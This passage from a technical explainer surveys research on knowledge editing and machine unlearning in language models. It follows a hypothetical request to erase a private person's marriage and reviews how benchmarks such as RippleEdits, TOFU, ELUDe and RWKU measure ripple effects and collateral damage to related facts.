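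A company handling an erasure request should test both directions before and after the deletion. If the model could never name Xavier's wife, its failure to name her afterwards doesn't show whether the deletion worked. This problem is more likely with a private person, whose marriage may appear on only one page, with the names in one order. Rare facts are also harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro could complete 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages in context, but without reasoning it answered questions about only 63.3% of those facts.

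A model may recall a fact that seems to be missing when a user supplies related facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) describes a Gemini model that could not name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of facts about the other kings. Someone who mentions Wyatt, the coast and the high school might get Camila's name in the same way.

### Six tests for a changed marriage

Changing one fact should often change others. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of other triples that a model needs to add, modify or delete to match the world after the edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, uses six criteria, which the table applies to an edit that replaces Xavier with Martin Hale as Camila's husband.

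| Criterion | What should happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from the edit by a rule change with it | Martin's wife is Camila, and Xavier's wife is no longer Camila |
| Compositionality I | The model combines the edit with facts about the new object | The occupation of Camila's husband is now Martin's occupation |
| Compositionality II | The model reaches the edit from a different subject | The husband of Dana's coauthor is now Martin |
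| Subject aliasing | The edit applies to other names for the subject | "C. Flores" is also married to Martin |
| Preservation | Adding an object to a list leaves the others on it | If the edit adds Martin to a list of everyone Camila has married, Xavier stays on the list |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject stay the same | Camila's birthplace is still Tucson |

Cohen and colleagues built the benchmark from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. Its 4,000 edits cover 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. For the random and popular facts, they replaced the true object with another of the same type. For example, one edit changes Bill Gates's spouse to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina. They wrote rules and question templates for 54 relations and used these to generate about 19 to 27 test questions per edit automatically. They scored only edits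 that had worked, and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

The editing methods did badly, with average scores for ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, ranging from 38% to 66% across models and types of edit. Accuracy on aliases was high, at least 86.8% in every setting, but accuracy on logical generalization varied much more. With ROME on GPT-J, it was 53.8% for random facts and only 5.5% for popular subjects, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject.

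The low scores for relation specificity matter most to anyone who wants to remove one fact and keep the rest. On GPT-2, ROME scored 37.6% and MEMIT 39.1%, although the model had answered every question correctly before the edit. If the same happened to Camila, editing the fact about her husband would more likely than not make the answer about her birthplace wrong. These models are old and small, but the shared key is a reason to expect some damage of this kind.

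Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers for each of several combinations of model and method. At least 68% were new errors, including wrong names, unrelated text and replies such as "unknown". In the rest, the model kept its old answer. Placing the new fact in the prompt, with the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights, beating ROME by 29 points on one LLaMA model. Prompting helps with updating a model but much less with erasure, since it leaves the old fact in the weights.

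Other benchmarks test longer chains of facts. MQuAKE, from the same year as RippleEdits, consists of multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine an edited fact with one or more others. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) criticizes multi-hop tests for their synthetic scenarios and tests based on formal logic for the amount of work it takes to write the rules.

### Why unrelated facts change together

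An ideal editor would change only the facts that depend logically on the edit. In practice, the change also depends on which weights the facts share. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured this sharing with gradients. The gradient of an answer shows how its probability would respond to a small change in each weight. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of two facts:

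$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\right)$$

Here $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and answer for fact $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. When the score is near 1, a weight change that makes one answer more likely tends to make the other more likely too, while near 0 such a change has little effect on the other answer.

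Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 with ROME and MEMIT, using the RippleEdits benchmark. Edits spread better to dependent facts with higher gradient similarity (GradSim) to the edited fact, with a correlation of up to 0.85. But the edits did not always spread logically. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the statement and its negation were very similar, so the edit made the same answer more likely for both. The models also tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks.

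Editing a fact in one language can also leave it unchanged in another. When Qin and colleagues edited a fact in English or Chinese and asked the model about it in the other language, GradSim was close to zero and the edit mostly failed to carry over. A company that removed a model's knowledge of Camila's marriage in English would therefore need to check separately whether the model still revealed it in Spanish.

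These results are correlations, strongest for facts that ought to change. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that ought to stay the same. GradSim may help predict whether an edit to Camila's marriage also changes the model's answers about Xavier's marriage to her, but this experiment gives no reason to think it can predict whether the model forgets what Xavier teaches.

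Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* that edits mainly disturb facts whose embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text, are similar to those of the edited fact, even when no path in the knowledge graph connects them. The best existing editor severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. Retraining the model on the most-changed facts reduced the effect by about 55%. A company that checked only Camila's relatives and coauthors could miss damage to facts about a stranger whose biography resembles hers.

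Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five knowledge-editing methods on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same also changed. The damage was worse when the facts to preserve had keys close to one another or to the edited fact's key. Facts about a person's family might well form such a cluster, though the study did not test families in particular.

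The paper's method plans the changes to a fact and its dependents together, limits changes that would affect facts meant to be preserved, and rejects an edit if the plan looks unreliable. On Llama 3, it scored 72.1% for logical generalization and 72.4% for relation specificity, compared with 63.1% and 58.7% for the best competing methods. More than a quarter of the answers about facts meant to be preserved were still wrong.

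### Spreading an edit by rules

An editor can also first work out which other facts should change, then edit them all. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) extracted 3,120 candidate rules from Wikidata by looking for relations that often occur together, then used a language model to judge which rules hold generally. Under one rule, a person's mother is the spouse of the person's father. If an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, ChainEdit asks the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and adds a second edit that makes Mary the mother of Alice. It then applies both edits together with an existing method such as MEMIT.

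With MEMIT on Llama 3, this raised logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%, but the share of original edits that succeeded fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. Dong and colleagues attribute the fall to a weakness in how MEMIT handles several edits to the same subject, and a modified version raised the share to 98.2%. The same weakness could also affect an attempt to remove everything about Camila, since all of those changes would have the same subject.

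Dong and colleagues also checked whether RippleEdits was an unfair test of the older methods. A model that places a university in the wrong city will fail a question about where a graduate lives, even if it applied the edit correctly, so they removed questions that depended on facts the model lacked. The unaided editor still scored only 19.5% on logical generalization, so gaps in the model's other knowledge do not explain most of the failures.

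The rules are not always reliable. From the rule about mothers, ChainEdit also derives an instruction that when a person's spouse is edited, the new spouse becomes the mother of that person's children. If Xavier married someone else, this would wrongly give Wyatt a new mother.

Some rules permit incompatible changes. If an edit makes two people siblings, a rule that siblings share a father could assign the second person's father to the first, or the first person's father to the second. Dong and colleagues write out both options and leave the choice to the user or another system.

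### What a deletion leaves undefined

Despite these difficulties, one can usually work out what follows from an edit. If an edit makes Martin Camila's husband, then Martin's wife is Camila, and her husband's occupation is whatever Martin does. Cohen and colleagues used such inferences to generate thousands of test questions with expected answers. A deletion, however, doesn't describe a changed world. Camila is still married to Xavier, and the company only wants the model to stop holding that fact.

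These editing methods need a new answer at each step, and a deletion doesn't supply one. ROME searches for the vector $v_*$ that makes the new answer likely. ChainEdit's rule about mothers looks up the new father's spouse, so it has nothing to look up if the father is blank. Researchers who adapt these editors to remove a person therefore have to choose a substitute answer.

Any substitute has drawbacks. Replacing Xavier with Martin would leave the model with a false claim about Camila, which is still her personal data. The word "unknown" avoids that, but the DiCaprio experiments suggest it could spread to other questions about Camila, as "Syria" spread in those experiments.

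The difference is clearest in questions that depend on the marriage:

| Question | After an edit to Martin | After deleting the marriage |
|---|---|---|
| What is the occupation of Camila's husband? | Martin's occupation | No agreed answer; "chemistry teacher" would point to Xavier |
| Who is Xavier's wife? | Not Camila | No agreed answer; "unknown", a refusal and "he is not married" are all possible |
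| Is Xavier married? | Not settled by the edit | No agreed answer; "yes" is true but reveals part of the deleted fact |
| What does Xavier teach? | Chemistry | Chemistry |

As the third row shows, an edit can work much like a deletion for one of the people involved. It determines who Martin's wife is, but it removes Xavier's wife without giving him another.

Retraining a model without the deleted data would not supply the missing answers, because its answers would depend on what the company left out. The lack of agreed answers also makes editing scores a poor guide to deletion. Cohen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected name, so "unknown" was a failure. Such replies made up 45% of the errors they examined for ROME on LLaMA. After a deletion, Camila might want some of those replies. Scores for facts that should not change are a better guide, since everyone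 can agree that Xavier still teaches chemistry.

Logic does not determine how far a deletion should spread, either. Suppose the company wants to remove the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt, and also to stop the model from deducing it from her marriage to Xavier and Xavier being Wyatt's parent. Removing either fact would block the deduction. But removing the marriage deletes a fact about Xavier that is also Camila's data, whereas removing the parentage deletes a fact about Xavier and Wyatt that is probably not Camila's data at all.

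## Methods for removing one person from a model

Most unlearning methods start from a forget set, usually a list of questions with the answers the model should forget. Camila is unlikely to supply one. If her request contains only her name, the company must first find out what the model knows about her and decide which of those facts to list. Those choices largely determine what happens to the facts she shares with Xavier.

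### Finding what a model holds about a person

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces WikiMem, a dataset for testing such facts one at a time. It has 5,650 sentence templates covering 243 properties that Wikidata records about people, including occupation, spouse and blood type. To test a model for Camila's marriage to Xavier, an auditor would complete a sentence about her spouse with Xavier's name, then with each of 100 other names, and check whether the model favors the true version.

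Raw probabilities would be misleading, because a model may find some names likely for anybody's husband. Staufer therefore scores each candidate answer $v$ for a person $h$ as

$$s(h,v) = \big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(h,v)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}\big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big]$$

NLL is the sentence's negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigns the sentence a higher probability. The first bracket measures how much likelier "Xavier Ross" becomes when the sentence names Camila instead of a generic subject $h_0$, such as "this person". The second bracket subtracts the effect of scrambled names $\tilde h$ that only look like hers, and $\alpha$, set to 1, scales that correction. The model counts as having memorized the marriage if Xavier gets the highest score.

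Staufer tested Llama 3.1 8B on facts about 200 people, half of them with little presence on the web. By a strict count, the model had memorized 38.8% of the tested facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others. When one successful wording was enough to count a fact as memorized, the rate for the well-known people rose above 80%. This lenient count seems more suitable for an erasure request, since a user needs only one successful wording to retrieve a fact.

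The experiments covered occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. Although WikiMem has templates for spouses, Staufer did not test any fact about a second person. The templates also start from the person being audited. An audit of Camila would prompt the model for her spouse, but finding out whether the model names her as Xavier's wife would require a separate audit of him.

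WikiMem requires the auditor to know the right answer in advance. MAGE, the method in *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), requires only a name or a short description. It prompts the model about the person many times and records which people, places and works appear in the replies. It keeps those that appear often enough, queries the model about each of them in connection with the person, and links the results into a "memory graph". MAGE then follows paths through the graph, favoring the strongest links, and prompts the model to turn each link into a question.

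The answer to each of MAGE's forget questions is the person who wants to be forgotten. For Taylor Swift, one question is which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014. The equivalent for Camila would be "Who is Xavier Ross's wife?", so MAGE would target the model's ability to name Xavier's wife but might leave it able to name Camila's husband. MAGE also generates questions about Camila's neighbors, the people and things connected to her, from paths that don't include her. Those questions could preserve the model's knowledge of Xavier's job but not of his marriage.

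MAGE reduced a model's score on facts about famous people from 0.68 to 0.33 when combined with negative preference optimization, an algorithm described below. Its score on neighbor facts also fell, from 0.69 to 0.40. With MAGE, the requester doesn't write the forget set. Li and colleagues warn that a malicious requester who did could include other people's data and have it deleted without those people's permission.

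Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, prepare for deletion requests by attaching an external memory, with a removable entry for each person, to a classifier that predicts attributes such as age group. To forget someone, they delete that person's entry and briefly retrain the classifier on one sample from that person and data about others. This was up to 54.8 times faster than full retraining, but they caution that the rest of the classifier may still hold information about the person. The method is not designed for language models, and a marriage would be hard to represent this way because a fact about two people does not belong in one person's entry.

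### Making an answer less likely

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning algorithm, reverses ordinary training. It adjusts the weights to make the right answer less likely, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a question in the forget set, such as "Who is Camila's husband?", and $y$ is its answer. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the algorithm can keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped answering "Xavier Ross", and those changes damage its other knowledge. In *OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024), gradient ascent alone reduced the model's score on questions about people connected to the removed person from 61.4% to zero. A model in that condition could not name Xavier's wife, as intended, but it also could not say what he teaches.

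The usual remedy is to keep training on the retain set at the same time, by adding

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

With this term, the score for connected people returned to 61.4%. A variant penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new model's predictions on the retain set differ from the old model's.

Once there is a retain set, the effect of training on "Who is Xavier's wife?" depends on where the company puts the question. If it goes in the retain set, training reinforces the marriage as a fact about Xavier while removing it as a fact about Camila. If it goes in the forget set, the model loses a fact about Xavier. A company that lists facts only under Camila's name might put it in neither. The loss function then doesn't include the question, and the model may well still answer "Camila Flores",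 since the experiments on the reversal curse suggest that models recall the two directions of a fact separately.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), introduced in 2024, pushes less hard as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. In the form that Choi and colleagues use, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\eta \log \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

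where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\eta$ is a setting. Differentiating this gives the same direction as gradient ascent, multiplied by $\eta$ and by a weight

$$w = \frac{p_\theta^{\,\eta}}{p_\theta^{\,\eta} + p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\eta}}$$

The weight starts at one half. With $\eta = 0.1$, the value used in these experiments, it is still about one third when the answer has become a thousand times less likely. This slow decline may help explain why NPO without a retain set also reduced the score for connected people to zero. With a retain set, how NPO treats the question about Xavier's wife depends on the same choice between the two lists.

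Methods that use only the forget set also cannot, in general, match a model that never saw the data, because their results depend on the order in which the model learned its training data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in different orders, then made each model unlearn the same dataset. The order affected both gradient ascent and NPO, and forgetting was usually slowest when the models had learned the unwanted data last. The paper also proves that, for a simpler class of linear models, the differences grow exponentially with the number of gradient ascent steps. The proof does not cover methods with a retain set.

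### Training a refusal

A company can instead train the model to reply "I don't know" to every question in the forget set. The loss is the ordinary training loss with a refusal $r$ in place of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{refuse}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(r\mid x)\big]$$

Some versions use preference optimization, which makes the refusal more likely and the original answer less likely at the same time.

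Refusal training changes how a model responds to questions but may have little effect on the information it stores. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 100 famous people from the RWKU benchmark, which also tests neighbor facts. After refusal training, Llama 3 8B's score on direct questions about the target fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7.

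The model also refuses questions about other people. Its score on direct questions about neighbor facts fell from 85.3 to 45.6, while its score on fill-in-the-blank prompts about them fell only from 95.6 to 86.9. Such a model might refuse to say who Xavier's wife is, or even what he teaches, and still complete the sentence "Xavier Ross is married to". On Llama 3.1 the effect was broader, and the neighbor score on fill-in-the-blank prompts fell from 82.0 to 24.3. Refusal training can therefore hide facts about Xavier that Camila never asked to remove, without reliably removing the marriage.

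### Fictional authors and the choice of forget set

Much of the early evidence on these algorithms came from TOFU, the benchmark built on GPT-4's profiles of fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the profiles, then use an algorithm to remove some of the authors. They test the resulting model on the forgotten authors, the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts. Because they have all the data about the fictitious authors, they can also train a comparison model without the forgotten profiles. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the outputs of the unlearned model and the comparison model. A high value means that the test found no significant difference between them.

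The author profiles in TOFU are independent of one another. No fact belongs to two profiles, so forgetting one author never requires deciding what to do about a marriage or paper shared with another. A method could get a perfect score on TOFU without having a good way to handle Camila's marriage. Li and colleagues also found that the memories they could recover about these authors were often sparse and weakly connected.

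TOFU also supplies a complete forget set, which a real company would lack. To test how much that matters, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, had a version of Llama 2 7B write questions about an author, answer them and check its answers repeatedly. They kept 20 question-answer pairs that it consistently confirmed. With NPO and a retain set, forget quality was 0.53 with TOFU's complete list but only 0.09 with the model's own list.

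The model's lists missed much of what it had learned. Lists of 20 pairs scored 0.31 for similarity to the complete list, and lists of 40 scored 0.41, but collecting 40 pairs took about 36 rounds of prompting instead of about 6. Longer lists improved forgetting, but with four of the five algorithms they also damaged the model's other abilities. The fifth, a form of refusal training, avoided this damage but left the facts easy to recover. Even after unlearning with the complete list, the model picked the right answer from a set of options 51.5% of the time, down from 65.5%.

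Ma and colleagues also discarded any question that did not contain the target's name. If a company did this for Camila, the forget set would exclude "Who is Xavier's wife?", even though MAGE would generate that kind of question. The filter would therefore determine whether the algorithm ever acts on the marriage as a fact about Xavier.

TOFU may also be a misleading test of side effects. Ma and colleagues found that facts added by fine-tuning were more easily damaged than facts from the model's original training. Three of the five algorithms did more damage to the model's knowledge of the other fictitious authors than to its knowledge of real authors and general facts. That difference largely disappeared when the researchers removed knowledge of real celebrities, which the model had learned in its original training. Damage to knowledge of other fictitious authors is therefore a poor estimate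 of what would happen to the model's knowledge of Xavier and Dana.

### Real people and their neighbors

Choi and colleagues built a dataset called ELUDe from Wikipedia to test the removal of people and things that a model already knows. It has 20 targets, chosen from the most viewed pages, and each target has 10 neighbors, all of them people. For the neighbors, the researchers chose the most viewed pages that link to the target's page and are linked from it. GPT-4o turned the pages into 15,651 questions to forget and 90,954 to retain.

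The forget questions came from the target's page, so some were about other people. One was about the occupation of Cristiano Ronaldo's mother. The researchers checked the questions for one target and judged that about 14% of the forget set was not about the target. They accepted any question in the retain set that did not discuss the target.

Under these rules, the marriage would go in the forget set, drawn from Camila's page, and Xavier's teaching job would go in the retain set, drawn from his. Xavier's page might also yield the question "Who is Xavier's wife?", but the researchers would count it as an error in the retain set because it discusses Camila. In effect, ELUDe assigns a shared fact to the person who asks for removal. If Camila's page also mentioned that her husband teaches chemistry, his job could end up in both sets.

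Choi and colleagues' own algorithm, Opt-Out, adds a third term to NPO and the retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RT}} + \lambda\, SW_p(\theta,\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original weights, and $SW_p$ approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total effort needed to turn one distribution of numbers into another. Calculating it exactly for billions of weights would take too much compute, so Opt-Out averages the distance over random one-dimensional projections. The method is meant to let the weights that matter for forgetting move further while restraining those that matter for everything else.

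On Llama 3.1 8B, Opt-Out reduced the score on questions about the target from 63.7% to 6.3%, while the score on questions about neighbors barely changed, going from 61.4% to 62.0%. However, the neighbors' truth-ratio score, which reflects how strongly the model prefers a correct answer to similar wrong ones, fell from 50.7 to 40.0. The main score on general instructions unrelated to any of these people also fell, from 47.7% to 35.9%.

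The final test used new questions about the neighbors, but the model had trained on other questions about the same people. The experiment therefore shows that a company can largely protect the people it has listed. When Choi and colleagues left neighbors out of training and retained only general instructions, forgetting worked about as well but retention was much worse.

The new distance term contributed less to protecting neighbors. Compared with plain NPO and a retain set, it raised the overall forgetting score from 82.6 to 87.8 but left the overall retention score unchanged at 46.6. Xavier would therefore benefit more from being on the company's list than from the new algorithm. The list would protect the model's knowledge of his job but not of his marriage, because the retain set is supposed to exclude every question about Camila.

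### Editing every fact under one name

Han and colleagues' method, Consistency-Aware Editing (CAE), adapts knowledge editing to remove a whole person from a model. It collects facts about the target from Wikidata, turns them into prompts and paraphrases the prompts. It then selects a few dozen prompts whose keys, the vectors that represent the subject inside the model, cover most of the variation among the keys.

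For each prompt $x_j$, CAE searches for a change $\delta_j$ to the hidden state $h_j$ that makes a reply such as "unknown" likely:

$$\delta_j = \arg\min_{\delta}\left[-\log p(\text{unknown}\mid x_j;\,h_j+\delta) + \lambda\left\|(h_j+\delta)-\frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k<j}(h_k+\delta_k)\right\|^2\right]$$

The second term keeps each altered state close to the average of the earlier ones. Without it, the changes for Camila's birthplace and her marriage could move the same weights in different directions. CAE then inserts the changes into MEMIT's formula.

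The table gives Han and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over the 100 people. A good method has a low score in the first column and a high score in the second.

| Method | Facts about the target | Neighbor facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| Refusal training | 33.1 | 67.4 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 |

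CAE removed the most knowledge about the target. MEMIT and gradient ascent both preserved more neighbor knowledge than CAE, although Han and colleagues describe CAE as better at preserving it. In a smaller test with 10 people, CAE's neighbor score fell from 87.6 to 53.5.

Like ROME and MEMIT, CAE looks up a fact by its subject, so the model might still answer "Camila Flores" when someone asks who Xavier's wife is. Han and colleagues report that CAE works less well when a question doesn't contain the target's name. This weakness also makes the model less likely to forget that Xavier is married.

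### Penalizing only the words that give the answer

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should LLMs Forget* that only a few words in an answer reveal the fact. In the sentence "Stephen King's first published novel is Carrie", everything before the last word is ordinary English or repeats the question. Gradient ascent would make the whole sentence less likely, whereas their method, KARU, concentrates on the point where the title *Carrie* begins.

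They call the target a "knowledge association", meaning the link from a question to its answer and not a link between two people. Formally, it is the model's distribution over the next token,

$$\mathcal{K}_\theta(z) = \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid z)$$

where $z$ is the question plus the reply up to the point where the answer starts. KARU uses reinforcement learning: the model writes replies, and a reward makes some tokens more likely in the future and others less likely. For questions in the forget set, tokens that give the answer earn −1 and tokens that express a refusal earn +1. For retained questions the signs are reversed. Another term spreads probability over many possible answers, so that the model does not simply become confident in a different husband.

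KARU also protects some retained facts more than others. Xu and colleagues found that the retained items closest to the forget set, as measured by the model's internal representations, lost the most. They therefore train more often on the closest items, with the sampling weight

$$w(x') = 1+\beta\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\mathrm{rank}(x')}{\lceil\alpha |D_r|\rceil}\right)$$

The closest items have the lowest ranks. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the share of the retain set that gets extra weight, and $\beta$ sets the amount of extra weight. In one version of the method, this weighting raised the neighbor score from 65.3 to 71.1.

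That version of KARU reduced Llama 3 8B's score on target facts from 76.9 to 22.6, while the neighbor score fell from 87.6 to 71.1. The best earlier reinforcement learning method reached 32.5 on target facts and 71.9 on neighbors. KARU removed considerably more target knowledge with about the same loss of neighbor knowledge.

KARU treats "Who is Camila's husband?" and "Who is Xavier's wife?" as separate associations because their answers are different names. The second question would probably be among the items closest to the forget set. If the company retained it, KARU would train the model on it more often than on most facts, and the model would keep naming Camila. If the company put it in the forget set instead, training would penalize the model for answering with her name.

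### Weakening the internal signature of a person

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, try to weaken whatever inside the model represents the person. Their method, ERUF, runs prompts about the target and prompts about other subjects, records the activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes each prompt), and takes the difference between the averages:

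$$d = \mathrm{mean}(S_{\mathrm{pos}}) - \mathrm{mean}(S_{\mathrm{neg}})$$

The result is a direction associated with the target. A temporary component then splits each hidden state into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it, $h = h_\parallel + h_\perp$, and shrinks only $h_\parallel$. A gate, $\sigma(k(z-\tau))$, controls the strength of the shrinking, where $z$ measures how closely the state aligns with the direction, $\tau$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply the gate opens. ERUF then trains a small set of additional weights to reproduce the effect and removes the component. This training also penalizes the tokens in the target's name.

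Mahmood and colleagues tried to recover the targets indirectly through aliases, descriptions, clues about relationships and other prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, these attempts succeeded 63.89% of the time before unlearning, 20.15% after ERUF and 54.41% after Opt-Out. In a separate test, half of the Opt-Out model's replies contained the target's name. The comparison comes from a single run by the developers of a rival method, but it gives reason to doubt that Opt-Out's low scores on ELUDe mean the information is gone.

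ERUF can also hide a person without removing the underlying information. A Llama model with 3 billion weights never named the target in its replies, but it gave words associated with the target about three times as much probability as before. Mahmood and colleagues classify this outcome as obfuscation.

ERUF is more likely than CAE to stop a model from naming Camila when someone asks about Xavier's wife, because it targets indirect clues and penalizes the model for outputting her name. It is less clear whether the model would retain the other facts about Xavier. ERUF changed most standard models' ability to predict ordinary text by less than 3%, but that measure is too broad to show whether a model has forgotten that Xavier teaches chemistry.

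### Whether well-connected facts survive

A marriage may have many connections to other facts in a model, through children, addresses and shared friends. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether such connections make a fact harder to remove. They built one graph from the Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010, linking names and other items that appear together. They then gave each of 1,200 prompts per graph a score based on the items it mentions:

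$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \sum_{n}\mathrm{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\mathrm{hops}(n)}$$

Here $\mathrm{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt mentions item $n$, and $\mathrm{hops}(n)$ is the number of links between that item and the nearest of the graph's most prominent members. A prompt scores higher if it names more people and if they are closer to the center.

Before unlearning, the four models Shah and colleagues tested recalled facts more often when the prompt had a high score, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. They then applied two unlearning methods. The first, known as WHP after its original use on Harry Potter, trains the model to continue prompts about the target with generic text. It weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. The second, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, reversed the relationship, so that better-connected prompts tended to bring out the facts less often, with correlations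 of −0.14 to −0.25.

Gradient ascent does the most damage to well-connected facts. One explanation is that these facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. WHP mainly replaces the model's answers and may leave the underlying connections in place.

To test whether connections cause the difference, Shah and colleagues rewrote prompts to name more or fewer items without changing the question. Adding names raised recall from 11% to 69% after WHP but lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. Removing names lowered recall from 74% to 12% after WHP but raised it from 37% to 62% after gradient ascent.

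These results support a causal effect of the prompt, but they are weaker evidence about how the model stores facts, because an extra name may simply be a useful hint. After gradient ascent, recall began at 37% for the highly connected prompts and 13% for the poorly connected ones, the reverse of what a negative correlation would suggest. The negative correlations are also small, with connectedness accounting for only about 2% to 6% of the variation in recall.

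If the pattern holds for private people, a company should vary how it asks about Xavier after removing Camila. After WHP, a question that mentions Wyatt and Dana might bring back Camila's name when "Who is Xavier's wife?" does not. After gradient ascent, the short question might reveal more. Shah and colleagues tried to remove each subject as a whole, so their experiments do not show what happens to connected facts that a company wants to keep.

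## What other people lose when one person is removed

Removing Camila from a model can also remove two facts about her husband, Xavier. One is that he is married to her, which the AI company deleted on purpose. The other is that he teaches chemistry, which nobody asked to have removed. Only the loss of the fact about his job counts as collateral damage. The usual tests either leave out the fact about the marriage or count its deletion as a success.

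### Testing the neighbors

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) built *RWKU*, the benchmark that later work, including KARU and CAE, used to test neighbor facts. It has 200 famous people as targets, with 13,131 questions about them and 11,379 about their neighbors. The researchers found the neighbors by following links on each target's Wikipedia page and keeping the popular ones.

RWKU defines a neighbor fact as one that is closely related to the target but not entirely within the scope of the request. If the target is Stephen King, the model should forget who wrote *The Shining* but still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Like ELUDe's rules, this definition treats a fact about two people as the requester's, so if Camila asked to be forgotten, her husband Xavier's job would be a neighbor fact but his marriage would not. RWKU's attacks on the treated model include questions whose answer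 is the target. For Camila, one would be "Who is Xavier's wife?", and a model that still named her would fail.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 targets. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects.

| Treatment | Facts about the target | Neighbor facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 |
| Instruction in the prompt to act as if the model had forgotten | 12.8 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
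| Training the model to prefer invented facts about the target | 41.9 | 55.2 | 64.1 |
| NPO, changing all the weights | 26.2 | 72.6 | 64.8 |
| NPO, training only a small set of added weights | 69.7 | 86.7 | 64.9 |
| Gradient ascent on text the model wrote about the target | 41.9 | 79.0 | 64.9 |
| Gradient ascent on the target's Wikipedia page | 41.4 | 68.1 | 65.5 |

The treatment that preserved neighbor facts best, with a score of 86.7, also left most of the target's facts in place. The instruction in the prompt lowered the score on neighbor facts by 35 points, even though it changed no weights.

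The two gradient ascent rows are the most useful for Camila's case. Both runs removed about the same amount of knowledge about the target, but the one that used the Wikipedia page did 11 points more damage to neighbors. Jin and colleagues note that such pages contain much that is irrelevant to the target. By the same logic, a company that trained a model against every document mentioning Camila would also train it against everything else in those documents, including Xavier's job.

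A developer who tested only a model's general abilities would miss these losses. NPO lowered scores on neighbor facts by 18 points but lowered scores on MMLU, a general exam, by less than one point. Xu and colleagues reported the same pattern in October 2026. The version of KARU that removed the most knowledge lowered scores on neighbor facts by about 16 points, while its MMLU score fell from 63.3 to 63.0.

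### Choosing what to compare with

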